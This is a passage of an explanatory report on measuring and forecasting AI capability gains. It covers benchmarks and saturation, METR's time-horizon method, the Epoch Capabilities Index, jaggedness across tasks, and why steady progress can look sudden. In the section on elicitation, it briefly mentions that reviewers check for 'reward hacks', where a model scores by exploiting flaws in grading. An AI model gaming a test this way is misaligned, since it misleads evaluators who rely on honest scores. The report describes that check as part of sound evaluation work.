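# Preparing for AI capability gains whose timing is hard to predict

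## What is a capability gain, and how is it measured?

A capability is a kind of task that an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do under stated conditions, whether or not anyone uses it for that. If a new system can fix a kind of software fault that last year's systems could not, that is a capability gain. The effects of a gain, such as a firm hiring fewer programmers, may come much later or not at all. Capabilities have grown quickly but unevenly for several years, and people who follow the field closely often cannot say whether a particular gain is six months or a year away. That makes it hard for workers, firms and governments to plan.

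### Where capabilities come from

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written for policymakers by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers build a current model in stages. In the first stage, pretraining, they train a neural network to predict what comes next in an enormous quantity of text and other data. A neural network is a very large set of simple calculating units whose connections change during training. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Predicting the next line of a chemistry textbook or a computer program is easier for a network that has learned some chemistry or programming, so the resulting "base model" has broad knowledge.

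Developers then refine the base model in post-training. A central method is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task and receives a score, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score can come from people's preferences between answers or, for mathematics and code, from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. With automatic checks, the model can train on a very large number of problems and learn whatever approaches work, including ones that no person showed it.

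A third source of capability is extra computation while the model answers. "Reasoning" models write out intermediate steps before replying. The *International AI Safety Report* gives the example of a riddle about something dark that lives up high until someone grinds it and sits dry until someone drowns it. A model without reasoning answered "sugar cube". A reasoning model compared a pencil, coffee beans and a candle with the clues and correctly answered "coffee bean".

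Finally, developers connect the model to tools such as a web browser, a code editor or a memory file. The connecting software, called scaffolding, turns the model into an agent, which can work through many steps to finish a task. For example, an agent can run a program it has written, read the error message and try again, instead of having to get the program right the first time.

According to the same experts, gains during 2025 came increasingly from post-training and from computing at the time of use, while earlier gains had come mostly from bigger models and more data. Because a gain can arrive without a new giant training run, anyone who watches only for those runs will miss some coming gains.

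### Benchmarks and elicitation

Evaluators usually measure a gain with a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. They give the same benchmark to many systems to compare them. Once the best systems all score near the top, the benchmark can no longer distinguish between them, and evaluators call it saturated.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when it meets two conditions. The scores of the top models (the study used the top five) must be so close that chance could explain the differences, and they must be near the highest score the benchmark seems to allow. A benchmark that meets only the first condition has stagnated. Its best models may all be stuck at 30%, and a new training method could spread their scores out again. Reaching human level isn't saturation either, since two models can both beat people and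 still differ measurably. Nearly half of the 60 language benchmarks in the study were saturated. Benchmarks curated by experts took longer to saturate, while keeping the test questions secret made little difference.

A score also depends on elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools and computing budget that evaluators use to draw out what a model can do. The evaluation nonprofit METR describes its procedure in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Staff first try a new model on a small practice set, choose scaffolding that suits it and remove failures unrelated to ability. They then run it six times on each task in a larger set, with limits on time and the amount of text it generates. Reviewers check the results for "reward hacks", runs in which the model earned points by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. Poor elicitation makes a model look weaker than it is. If someone builds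 better scaffolding half a year later, the same model's score rises.

### The time horizon

Benchmark scores have no natural unit, so knowing that a model scored 70% on one test and 40% on another gives little idea of what work it could do. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) proposed measuring capability in human working time.

The researchers assembled 170 tasks, mainly in software and machine learning. The shortest, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script, take a person seconds. One of the longer ones, speeding up a tool that tests trading strategies, takes eight hours. The researchers timed skilled professionals, who had about five years' experience on average, on most of the tasks. They defined a task's length as the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, an average that a single very slow attempt distorts less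 than it would an ordinary mean. For 21 tasks, they estimated the length themselves. Each AI agent then tried each task about eight times, and the researchers scored every attempt as a success or a failure.

Agents succeed less often as tasks get longer. To summarise this, the researchers fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that falls from near-certain success to near-certain failure. They plot it against the logarithm of human time, so that going from one hour to two counts as the same distance as going from ten to twenty. Two numbers fix the curve: the task length at which it crosses 50%, and its slope. The first number is the 50% time horizon. METR (2026) gives the full formula in a note on modelling assumptions, and it is easiest to follow when one rewrites it as odds:

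odds of success = (50% horizon ÷ task length)^slope

Take an invented model with a 50% horizon of four hours and a slope of 1.

| Time a skilled person needs | Odds of success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| 1 hour | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 4 hours | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 16 hours | 1 to 4 | 20% |

The 80% horizon of this model is one hour. An 80% success rate means four successes for every failure, and with this slope the model reaches that rate on tasks a quarter as long as its four-hour 50% horizon. With a slope of 0.5, the 50% horizon would still be four hours, but the 80% horizon would drop to 15 minutes. Real slopes are fairly shallow, because models sometimes fail at short tasks and sometimes manage long ones. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. The 80% horizon therefore matters more to someone who needs reliable work,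 though it still allows one failure in five.

The 50% and 80% horizons come from the same two-parameter curve, so they are not separate measurements. METR (2026), in a note on the method's limitations, points out that getting better at very long tasks can lower a model's 80% horizon. Getting better at short tasks can also lower the 50% horizon. METR's modelling note describes an experiment in which the results of one model, Claude Opus 4.6, were altered so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although the altered results were strictly better, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours, because the near-perfect results on short tasks made the fitted curve steeper.

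The time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, though people often misread it as how long an AI can work alone. METR says that agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon does not mean a 50% chance on every two-hour task. METR looked at how GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about two and a quarter hours, did on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. The model always solved about a third of them, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

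How long a task takes a person depends on how well they know the work. METR's testers were new to each task, as a new hire or freelancer would be. When Kwa and colleagues compared groups on repairs to METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. Difficulty for AI systems also doesn't rise evenly with human time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes, then climbs steadily. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

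With these qualifications, the measure allows comparisons over many years. Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon of the leading models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025. This trend is more robust than any single horizon estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that different treatments of the human timings changed the doubling time by less than 10%.

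Saturation has also affected the time horizon measure. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) introduced a larger set of tasks in January 2026, but METR (2026) already described it as nearly saturated in its February progress report. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented a further update for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The update added more open-ended tasks and tasks that take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

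### Joining many benchmarks on one scale

Another way around saturation is to link benchmarks together. Suppose an old model and a middling one were both scored on an easy test, and the middling one and a new one were both scored on a hard test. The old and new models have no test in common, but they can be compared through the middling one. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) did this with 179 models, 38 benchmarks and 1,324 scores. The research group Epoch AI maintains an updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which draws on 41 benchmarks according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

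The method borrows from educational testing, where examiners compare students who sat different papers. It gives each model a capability, and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope. A computer then searches for the values that best reproduce all the known scores under one rule:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

When a model's capability equals a benchmark's difficulty, its expected score is 50%. The benchmark's slope sets how fast the score changes around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML and ARC-AGI, two benchmarks with the same difficulty of about 145 points. A model that improves from 140 to 150 should go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. The same capability gain therefore raises the score more than twice as much on ARC-AGI.

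The ECI's units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and scores every other model relative to those two, so a model at 150 is not "15% better" than one at 130. The index also reduces each model to a single number, which Ho and colleagues call a simplification. In their data, Anthropic's Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images. A forecast of the ECI is therefore a poor guide to any one skill, especially when performance is jagged, meaning much stronger on some tasks than on others that people find no harder. Still, the ECI closely tracked the logarithm of METR's time horizons (an R² of 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect fit), even though it is calculated without any information about how long tasks take people.

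### Three dates, and what a forecast should state

"AI will be able to do this by next summer" can refer to three different dates.

The earliest is when the capability exists inside a company, which outsiders learn about late, if at all. In July 2025 an unreleased experimental OpenAI model reached gold-medal level on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a commentary on the risk report that Anthropic issued in August 2026, describes a more recent case. An unreleased "Model 2" scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's own researchers, against 54.8% for Claude Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Claude Mythos 5.

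The second date is the release date, when the public can use the capability. Most charts of progress, including METR's, plot models by this date. Finding out what a released model can do takes longer. METR needs at least one to two weeks to measure a model, often more, and skips some releases entirely.

The third date is when the capability changes work, which can be years after the others. By the end of 2025, leading models scored above 90% on undergraduate-level examinations in subjects from chemistry to law, but the *International AI Safety Report* found no effect on overall employment at that point. It found some signs of weaker demand for early-career workers in certain occupations, such as writing.

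A useful short-range forecast should specify which date it refers to, the task, the success rate, the conditions (which tools, what budget, how much human help), a deadline and a probability. "AI will soon replace junior programmers" specifies none of these. An invented example that specifies them all is: "By 30 June 2027 there is a 60% chance that a publicly available model, with METR's standard tools and budget and no human help, will have an 80% time horizon of at least eight hours on METR's software tasks." Anyone can check this forecast on that date. With many such forecasts, one can also check whether the events to which a forecaster gave a 60% chance happened about 60% of the time.

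Kwa and colleagues forecast when an AI system would reach a 50% horizon of one working month (167 hours) on software tasks. Extending the trend since 2019 gave a central date of mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide. Extending only the faster trend of 2024 and 2025 moved the date to around 2027. The interval left out the possibilities that the trend would change and that their tasks were a poor guide to real work, which they said accounted for most of their uncertainty.

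## Why do AI systems improve faster at some tasks than at others?

AI systems improve at very different rates on different tasks, and the pattern has little to do with what people find hard. In 2025 Google's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 points at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal, up from a silver-medal 28 the year before. Yet the best model at reading analog clocks was right only 50.1% of the time, compared with 90.1% for people. Stanford HAI's yearly survey, the *AI Index Report 2026*, gives these two results as an example of "jagged intelligence".

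AI models have since become much better at reading clocks. In *AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs*, Illingworth (2026) describes their improvement on ClockBench, a test that the technologist Alek Safar launched in September 2025 with 180 clock faces. At launch, the best model read 13.3% of the faces correctly, and its median error was an hour, compared with three minutes for people. A year later, the best model read 66.7% correctly, still well below the 90.7% that people achieved.

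Scores for using a computer started just as low and rose further. Stanford HAI reports that accuracy on OSWorld, which tests agents on small tasks in ordinary desktop software, rose from about 12% to 66.3% in a year, within 6 percentage points of human accuracy. By August 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 86.0% on the verified version of the test, and the best agent system had reached 90.2%, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026).

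Even a single step from one model to the next is uneven. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which announced that model in September 2026, compares it with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on dozens of tests, including these:

| Test | Kind of task | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenScore String Quartets (0 to 1) | Reading printed music | 0.19 | 0.84 |
| Terminal-Bench Science | Scientific computing | 22.4% | 64.6% |
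| AutomationBench | Professional workflows | 18.1% | 41.4% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Very hard mathematics | 83.0% | 97.6% |
| MedChemBench | Medicinal chemistry | 47.4% | 49.3% |
| LifeSciBench | Life sciences | 59.9% | 60.3% |

No one could have predicted from the mathematics scores alone that scores for reading music would soon improve more than fourfold, or that those for medicinal chemistry would hardly change.

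Judging research is another weak spot, even though models now do a good deal of research themselves. GPT-6 Astra helped prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie within 186 of each other, down from the previous best bound of 240. But in *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had models choose between the two AI safety research proposals in each of 92 pairs, and the best model matched the experts' labels only 60% of the time. They estimated that people would match the labels 77% of the time. With so few pairs, random guessing would quite often score anywhere between 40% and 60%, so even the best result is weak evidence of skill. In November Sarah Wang reran the test on newer models. None did clearly better than guessing, and GPT-6.2 Astra did worse.

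### Defining and measuring jaggedness

*Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) traces the observation that AI capabilities are uneven across tasks to Hans Moravec, who noted in 1988 that computers needed relatively little computation for high-level reasoning compared with low-level perception. In 2023, Dell'Acqua and colleagues described a "jagged technological frontier" after studying management consultants who used AI, which made them much better at some realistic tasks and worse at others that looked similar. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called the same unevenness "jagged intelligence".

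Morris and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, propose a way to put a number on it. People are uneven too, so they compare a model with the average of a group of people, not with any one person. An evaluator first picks a list of tasks. The list can cover cognitive abilities such as memory, practical skills such as coding, or the jobs for which people actually use AI, and each choice gives a different picture. For each task, the evaluator then calculates how far the model is from the human average, in units of how much people differ among themselves:

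z = (model's score − human average) ÷ human standard deviation

Any z value beyond a chosen limit, such as 3 in either direction, counts as that limit, so that one hugely superhuman skill doesn't outweigh the rest. The list of z values is the model's jaggedness profile, and its standard deviation is the jaggedness index. A model that is equally far above people at everything, or equally far below, has an index of zero.

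The worked example uses two Google models and two tasks, competition mathematics (AIME 2025) and visual puzzles (ARC-AGI-1). On AIME 2025, people averaged 6.24 with a standard deviation of 3.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.2, which gives it a z-score of 1.99.

| Model | Mathematics | Visual puzzles | Average | Jaggedness index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

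On this measure, the newer model is both better and less jagged. The example is only an illustration, though, and the index depends heavily on the choice of tests. AIME has 15 questions, so a perfect score would give a z of just 2.50. The mathematics score therefore had almost no room left to rise, and any decent improvement on the puzzles was bound to lower the index. The index also depends on which people the models are compared with. Morris and colleagues compare the mathematics score with experts. Compared with average adults, the same score would look far more superhuman, and both models would look more jagged.

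A model can also score low on some tasks because of how evaluators run the test. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar game-like environments. The same model scored 38.3% with two settings that preserved its earlier reasoning and condensed long sessions.

### Checkable answers and practice data

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) interviewed experts about what separated current models from AI that could automate most cognitive work. The resulting report identified eight limitations. AISI's *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems* describes six of them:

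- tasks whose results are hard to verify
- tasks that take people a long time
- messy, complex environments
- reliability
- adaptability, or learning on the job
- original insight

Parts of the list are out of date. AISI wrote that agents built to produce scientific papers mostly recycled existing ideas, but this is no longer true in mathematics, where AI has solved long-standing open problems. Still, several items point to reasons training works better for some tasks than for others.

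Checkability probably has the most support among these reasons. Automatic checks let developers train a model on many mathematics and programming problems. Nobody can check a business strategy that way, because the results may take years to appear and it is hard to say which decision caused them. Checkability would also explain the gap between FrontierMath and TASTE, since nobody knows for certain whether a research proposal was good until someone has carried it out.

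Checkability alone doesn't explain the slow progress on clock reading. A clock face has one correct reading, and anyone can generate as many labelled examples as they like, as Illingworth points out. Yet models were still misreading clocks when they won olympiad medals. Checkability makes fast progress possible, but developers still have to make use of it.

The amount of relevant training data matters too, because neural networks need far more examples than people do to learn the same thing. Clocks are a clear example, because watches in advertisements almost always show 10:10. Cazzaniga (2026), in *It's Always 10:10*, asked 52 image-generating models for pictures of three clocks. When the request mentioned no time, all three clocks showed 10:10 in 67% of the pictures. When it specified 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20 in digits, the 20 current models got all three right in only 34% of pictures. Describing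 the positions of the hands in words didn't help, but adding a drawn dial as a reference raised the figure to 75%. So the models could often draw the right time, but without a picture to copy they tended to draw the most common one.

Drawing clocks and reading them are different skills. Popular Science's *Why does AI suck at making clocks?* reports two hypotheses from Safar's study about why AI systems have trouble reading clocks. The training data may contain too few pictures of clocks, and a clock face may be hard to describe accurately in words.

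Scarce data doesn't always hold a model back, however. The environments in ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark from the settings experiment, are supposed to be new to the models, and GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%. OpenAI lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 7.8%, but without the two helpful settings that GPT-6 Astra had, so the comparison overstates the improvement. Even with those settings, the older model scored only 38.3% on the public tasks, so most of the gain must have come from something else. Perhaps practice on many other interactive tasks taught the newer model a general way of exploring.

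### Long tasks and missing context

The longer each attempt at a task takes, the less an AI system can practise it. AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* gives the example of a ten-hour video game. A billion practice runs would take ten billion hours. Founding a company takes years, so an AI in a data centre can't practise it through mass repetition at all.

Late feedback also contains less information. If a model fails after 300 decisions, the final score doesn't show which decisions caused the failure. The blog post draws on the concept of "effective horizon length" from Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast of AI progress. This is the average amount of data a model has to process before one can tell whether a small change to the model made it better or worse. The longer the horizon, the more computing a developer must use for each bit of learning.

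AI systems can be much better at short computer tasks than at long ones. XLANG Lab's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) replaced the two-minute tasks of the original benchmark with 108 workflows that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on the short tasks but completed only 20.6% of the long ones, and its completion rate fell towards zero on the longest.

Late feedback is probably not the only reason, because small errors also add up. Suppose an agent makes a fatal mistake on 1% of its steps and never notices. It would finish a 30-step job 74% of the time and a 300-step job only 5% of the time. Tasks in the old and new benchmarks take roughly 30 and 300 steps, respectively. People avoid this by checking their work, but the agents in the study spent less than 7% of their budget finding and repairing their own errors.

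AI systems sometimes improve quickly even at long tasks. GPT-6 Astra improved part of a bound on the gaps between prime numbers that mathematicians had failed to improve for more than 80 years. Such work can take people a long time, but a mathematician or a proof-checking program can verify each step as soon as it is written. The speed of improvement seems to depend more on how long a model waits for feedback than on how long the work takes.

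Many long tasks also depend on context that isn't in the instructions. In one OSWorld 2.0 task, an agent files an expense claim. It has to find the right amount among messy receipts, get the employee's details from an earlier report, respond to an email that arrives halfway through, and ask the user about an inconsistency. An employee who files such claims every month would know where to look. XLANG Lab found that agents clicked and coded well enough, but they lost track of constraints, missed new messages and guessed when they should have asked. AISI gives a similar example from outside the laboratory, in which Anthropic put a Claude model in charge of a vending machine and it didn't make a profit.

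Newer models are getting better at this kind of work. Claude Fable 5.1 fully completed 41.7% of the OSWorld 2.0 tasks, according to Steel.dev's *OSWorld 2*, but Anthropic modified the tasks and the grading, so that figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier 20.6%. In a test of simulated nine-hour workdays, with changing duties and organisational rules to follow, Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6%, according to EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026). Thirteen of the 18 models completed fewer than 20%. At least in a simulation, a need for context no longer prevents the best models from completing most of the work.

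A simulation is a favourable case because its designers must put the necessary information where the agent can find it. Illingworth describes knowledge that isn't recorded anywhere, for which "there is nothing to train on and no score to climb." For example, Claude recommended that he open an always-on chat community for his readers and called it low maintenance. After twenty years of running communities, he could tell at once that it would take up his evenings.

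### Images and the physical world

Moravec observed that machines struggle with physical tasks people find easy, and this still holds for robots in the home. Stanford HAI reports that robots succeed at 89.4% of manipulation tasks in one simulation but only 12% of real household tasks. Homes are much less predictable than simulations, and a robot can't practise in a real kitchen as fast as it can in a simulated one.

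Software has trouble with images too. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) tested models in November on 161 questions about scientific images, and the best, Gemini 4 Carbon, scored 64%. More tool use and longer reasoning don't reliably help. Claude Sonnet 5.5 used its tools 3.6 times as often per task as GPT-6.1 Sol but scored only one point higher, 60% to 59%. In an older results table from ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark*, the chat version of GPT-5 read 32.8% of clocks correctly, while the version set to reason at length read 11.1%. One possible explanation is that longer reasoning can't correct a model's initial misreading of the picture.

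But AI systems can get better at perception. The largest gain in OpenAI's table above was in reading printed music, which is a visual task. Driverless cars also now work on real streets. Waymo's were making about 450,000 trips a week in five US cities by 2025, and Apollo Go completed 11 million driverless rides in China that year. These cars operate mostly where the weather is good, with people ready to take over remotely. Driving is also a single task that several companies have worked on for many years, which leads to the last cause.

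### Where developers invest

Developers tend to improve what they measure, and they measure software work more than anything else. In *Toward agent benchmarks that reflect human work*, Zora Wang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford matched the tasks in agent benchmarks to statistics on American jobs. They found that the benchmarks lean towards software development, while most people do more varied work.

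OpenAI's results offer some support for the idea that models improve faster at tasks that get more attention. The company gave GPT-6 Astra what it calls "targeted training for professional environments", and the AutomationBench score more than doubled. Clock reading may be another example. Illingworth argues that models caught up because someone had created a benchmark for it. The models are unlikely to have memorised the answers, since Safar keeps the full set of clocks private, according to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock*. The timing fits Illingworth's argument, but models also got better at other visual tasks over the same period, so clock reading may have improved because of general progress.

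Attention isn't always enough. OpenAI built MedChemBench itself, so it presumably cares about medicinal chemistry, and the score rose by two points.

The causes tend to occur together, so it is difficult to say how much each contributes. Programming has automatic tests, huge archives of public code and mostly written instructions. It requires no contact with the physical world, and developers invest heavily in it. Its rapid progress fits all six explanations, so it can't help anyone choose between them. The exceptions are more informative, and they suggest that no single obstacle is decisive. A task that shares most of programming's advantages is a good candidate for the next fast gain. Performance on a task with just one of them might stay flat for a year or might, as with clock reading, suddenly improve.

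### Which organisations lose most

Uneven performance matters most to an organisation that happens to need what the system does badly. Gans (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, a working paper of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), models this. A benchmark scores a system on one mix of tasks, and every organisation has its own mix. The system does worse in use than on the benchmark exactly when the organisation's work is weighted towards the tasks it handles worst. One can write the difference as a sum over the types of task:

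extra errors in use = sum of (share of the firm's work − share of the benchmark) × error rate

Here is an invented example with two firms that buy the same system. The benchmark gives equal weight to three types of task.

| Type of task | Error rate | Share of benchmark | Share of Firm A's work | Share of Firm B's work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting letters | 2% | One third | 70% | 10% |
| Summarising contracts | 10% | One third | 20% | 20% |
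| Reconciling accounts | 30% | One third | 10% | 70% |
| **Overall error rate** | | **14%** | **6.4%** | **23.2%** |

Both firms see the same 14% error rate in the sales brochure. Firm A's system makes less than half as many errors as advertised, while Firm B's makes well over 50% more.

If the developer then halves the error rate on accounts, the benchmark error falls by 5 points, to 9%, while Firm A's falls by only 1.5 points and Firm B's by 10.5. The public score therefore understates the upgrade's value to Firm B and overstates its value to Firm A. Gans concludes that organisations may gain from auditing their own mix of tasks before they commit to a system, and that providers should publish results for each type of task so that buyers can reweight them. With separate results for each task, Firm B might use the system for letters and contracts but leave the accounts to its accountants.

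The example treats all errors as equally serious. *The benchmark trap*, an essay on LessWrong, points out that operators also have to weigh errors by their consequences. Accounts are only a tenth of Firm A's work but already produce nearly half of its errors. If a wrong balance does far more harm than a clumsy letter, Firm A has a problem as well.

A sales benchmark that the company Rox released in December 2026 showed a similar pattern. Most leading models averaged 85% to 91%, according to EconoTimes' *Rox’s Revenue Bench Finds Leading AI Models Fully Complete Only About 30%* (2026), but the leading systems fully completed only about 30% of the work. For revenue operations the completion rate was "close to zero", so a firm that wanted help with them would have learned very little from the average.

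### Will the unevenness fade?

Some people expect jaggedness, the unevenness of AI performance across tasks, to disappear. According to *The Turing Valley* (Ide and Talamàs, 2026), developers increasingly want to remove it because they are aiming for AI that performs consistently well across domains. Recent progress on particular weaknesses is encouraging for them, since performance on clock reading, printed music and short computer tasks improved enormously within a year or so. Morris and colleagues believe that jaggedness will last, but they accept that a sufficiently advanced system might be able to direct its own learning and remove its remaining weaknesses.

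The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell thinks the problem is more fundamental. In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, she argues that language models learn by passively predicting text, whereas people learn by acting in the world and caring about what happens. She cites a 2025 study in which Apple researchers added irrelevant details to simple arithmetic problems, such as that five of the kiwis someone picked were smaller than average. Every model they tested did substantially worse on the altered problems. Mitchell also quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, as saying that models "just generalize dramatically worse than people".

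The models in the Apple study are now old. GPT-6 Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3 is also hard to reconcile with a strong version of this view, because that benchmark tests how well a system performs in environments it hasn't encountered before. The poor results on TASTE are more consistent with it.

*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) also argues that unevenness could survive any amount of general improvement. It compares a model's knowledge to a bridge whose pylons stand for things the model gets right. The planks sag between the pylons, and long spans are dangerous. Suppose the spans alternate between 2 metres and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but someone crossing the bridge walks 80% of the distance on long spans, so the average they experience is 6.8 metres. Doubling the number of pylons everywhere shortens the spans to 1 metre and 4 metres. The bridge is safer,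 but the long spans are still four times the length of the short ones and make up 80% of the walk.

This example supports a narrower claim than it first appears to. Relative jaggedness is the same on both bridges, but a walker who can tolerate an average span of 6 metres can use only the second, where the average they experience is 3.4 metres. The result also depends on adding pylons evenly. If the engineers put both new pylons into the 8-metre span instead, they would split it into three spans of about 2.7 metres, and the bridge would be nearly even. Developers can do the equivalent only where they can find a model's weak spots and score its attempts to improve. They can do that for clocks, but nobody has yet found a cheap and reliable way to score a model's judgement of research proposals.

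## Why can steady progress look like a sudden jump?

A score can sit near zero for years and then shoot up within months, even though the skill behind it grew at a constant rate. This is partly because scores can't fall below 0% or rise above 100%, so they flatten at both ends. Many tasks also give no credit unless every step is right.

### Steady skill on an S-shaped curve

The ECI formula is easier to follow as odds:

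odds of success = e^(slope × (capability − difficulty))

If capability rises by the same amount every quarter, the odds of success on a task grow by the same factor every quarter. Similarly, with a slope of 1, each doubling of METR's time horizon doubles the odds of success on a task of fixed length. In this invented example, the odds double every quarter, starting from a 2% chance of success.

| Quarters passed | Odds of success | Score |
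|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 49 | 2% |
| 1 | 2 to 49 | 4% |
| 2 | 4 to 49 | 8% |
| 3 | 8 to 49 | 14% |
| 4 | 16 to 49 | 25% |
| 5 | 32 to 49 | 40% |
| 6 | 64 to 49 | 57% |
| 7 | 128 to 49 | 72% |

The score gains 2 points in the first quarter and 17 in the sixth, although the skill grows by the same amount in both. Someone who drew a straight line through the first three scores would expect the score to take more than three years to reach 50%, but it gets there within a year.

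The early doublings are also hard to distinguish from luck. On a test of 50 questions, going from 2% to 4% means getting two right instead of one, and a model with a true rate of 2% would get none right about a third of the time. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 very hard mathematics problems in each of two runs, and eight different problems across the two runs combined.

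A score of zero contains even less information. Ho and colleagues note that GPT-2 and its much weaker predecessor would both score 0% on FrontierMath, the benchmark those problems came from. They also suspect that their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because most results so far lie on the flat part of the curve. Their estimates of the leading models' capability rose at a fairly constant 0.55 units a year, about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, while individual benchmarks went from hard to saturated within months or years. The method assumes the S-shape but not a steady rise in capability, so these estimates are evidence that the rise was steady.

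Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, argues that extrapolating past scores works reasonably well for tasks that AI can already partly do. For tasks where AI scores close to zero, a straight line might put success decades or centuries away, so Erdil recommends looking at the task's inherent difficulty, including how much training data exists and how hard it is to get feedback.

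### Many steps in a row

Small errors add up in long tasks such as those in OSWorld 2.0. If errors are independent and a single one ruins the result, then:

success rate = (reliability per step)^(number of steps)

For a task of 100 steps, this gives:

| Reliability per step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% |
| 95% | 0.6% |
| 98% | 13% |
| 99% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 90% |

When a model's accuracy on each step of a long task rises from 90% to 95%, its error rate halves, but the share of tasks it finishes barely changes. Halving the error rate again, from 2% to 1%, nearly triples that share. Real agents sometimes catch their own mistakes, which makes the curve less steep, but the early gains are still nearly invisible.

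Running the same model many times can reveal gradual gains. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) gives the example of a problem with ten steps, each of which a model gets right half the time. The model would need 709 attempts for an even chance of solving it at least once. If its reliability rose to 90% per step, it would solve the problem on about a third of attempts.

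Epoch AI ran GPT-5 repeatedly on the easier part of FrontierMath, called Tiers 1–3. A single run solved 29% of the problems, while 32 runs together solved 46%. Including all recorded runs of other models brought the total to 57%. So for more than a quarter of the problems, some model could find a solution, but none could do so dependably. GPT-5.4 Pro later solved 50% in a single run, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

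Repeated runs give only limited early warning. Each doubling of the number of runs added less than the one before, and Epoch AI estimated that the models of October 2025 would never get past 70% however many runs they were given. Epoch AI gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each of ten unsolved problems, and the model solved none. That result can't distinguish a problem the model has no chance of solving from one it would solve once in 10,000 attempts, and a modest improvement in the model may be enough to solve the second kind.

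### The dispute over emergent abilities

In 2022, Wei and colleagues popularised the idea that language models gain some abilities abruptly as they get bigger. Their paper, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. In arithmetic, for example, scores stayed near zero as models grew and then climbed steeply.

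Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring rule often created the jump. In one large collection of tests, over 92% of the apparent cases occurred under just two scoring rules, neither of which gives credit for a near miss. For example, if a model adding large numbers gets each digit of a five-digit answer right half the time, it gets the whole answer right 3% of the time. This rises to 33% at 80% accuracy per digit, and to 77% at 95%. When Schaeffer and colleagues measured how far the answers were from the correct ones, the same models improved smoothly. They could also make image-recognition networks appear to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

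An accountant needs the whole sum to be right, so the jump is real for them whatever causes it. A smoother measure, such as accuracy per digit, is useful to a forecaster because it shows progress before the jump. But the forecaster has to know in advance which measure to follow, and for a task like writing a legal brief, it isn't obvious what would correspond to a digit.

### Predicting scores from training loss

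Pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, is one candidate for forecasting what a model can do. It usually falls smoothly as developers add computing power and data. If task scores followed loss closely, a developer could train a few small models, extrapolate to the loss of a large one and know roughly what the large one could do.

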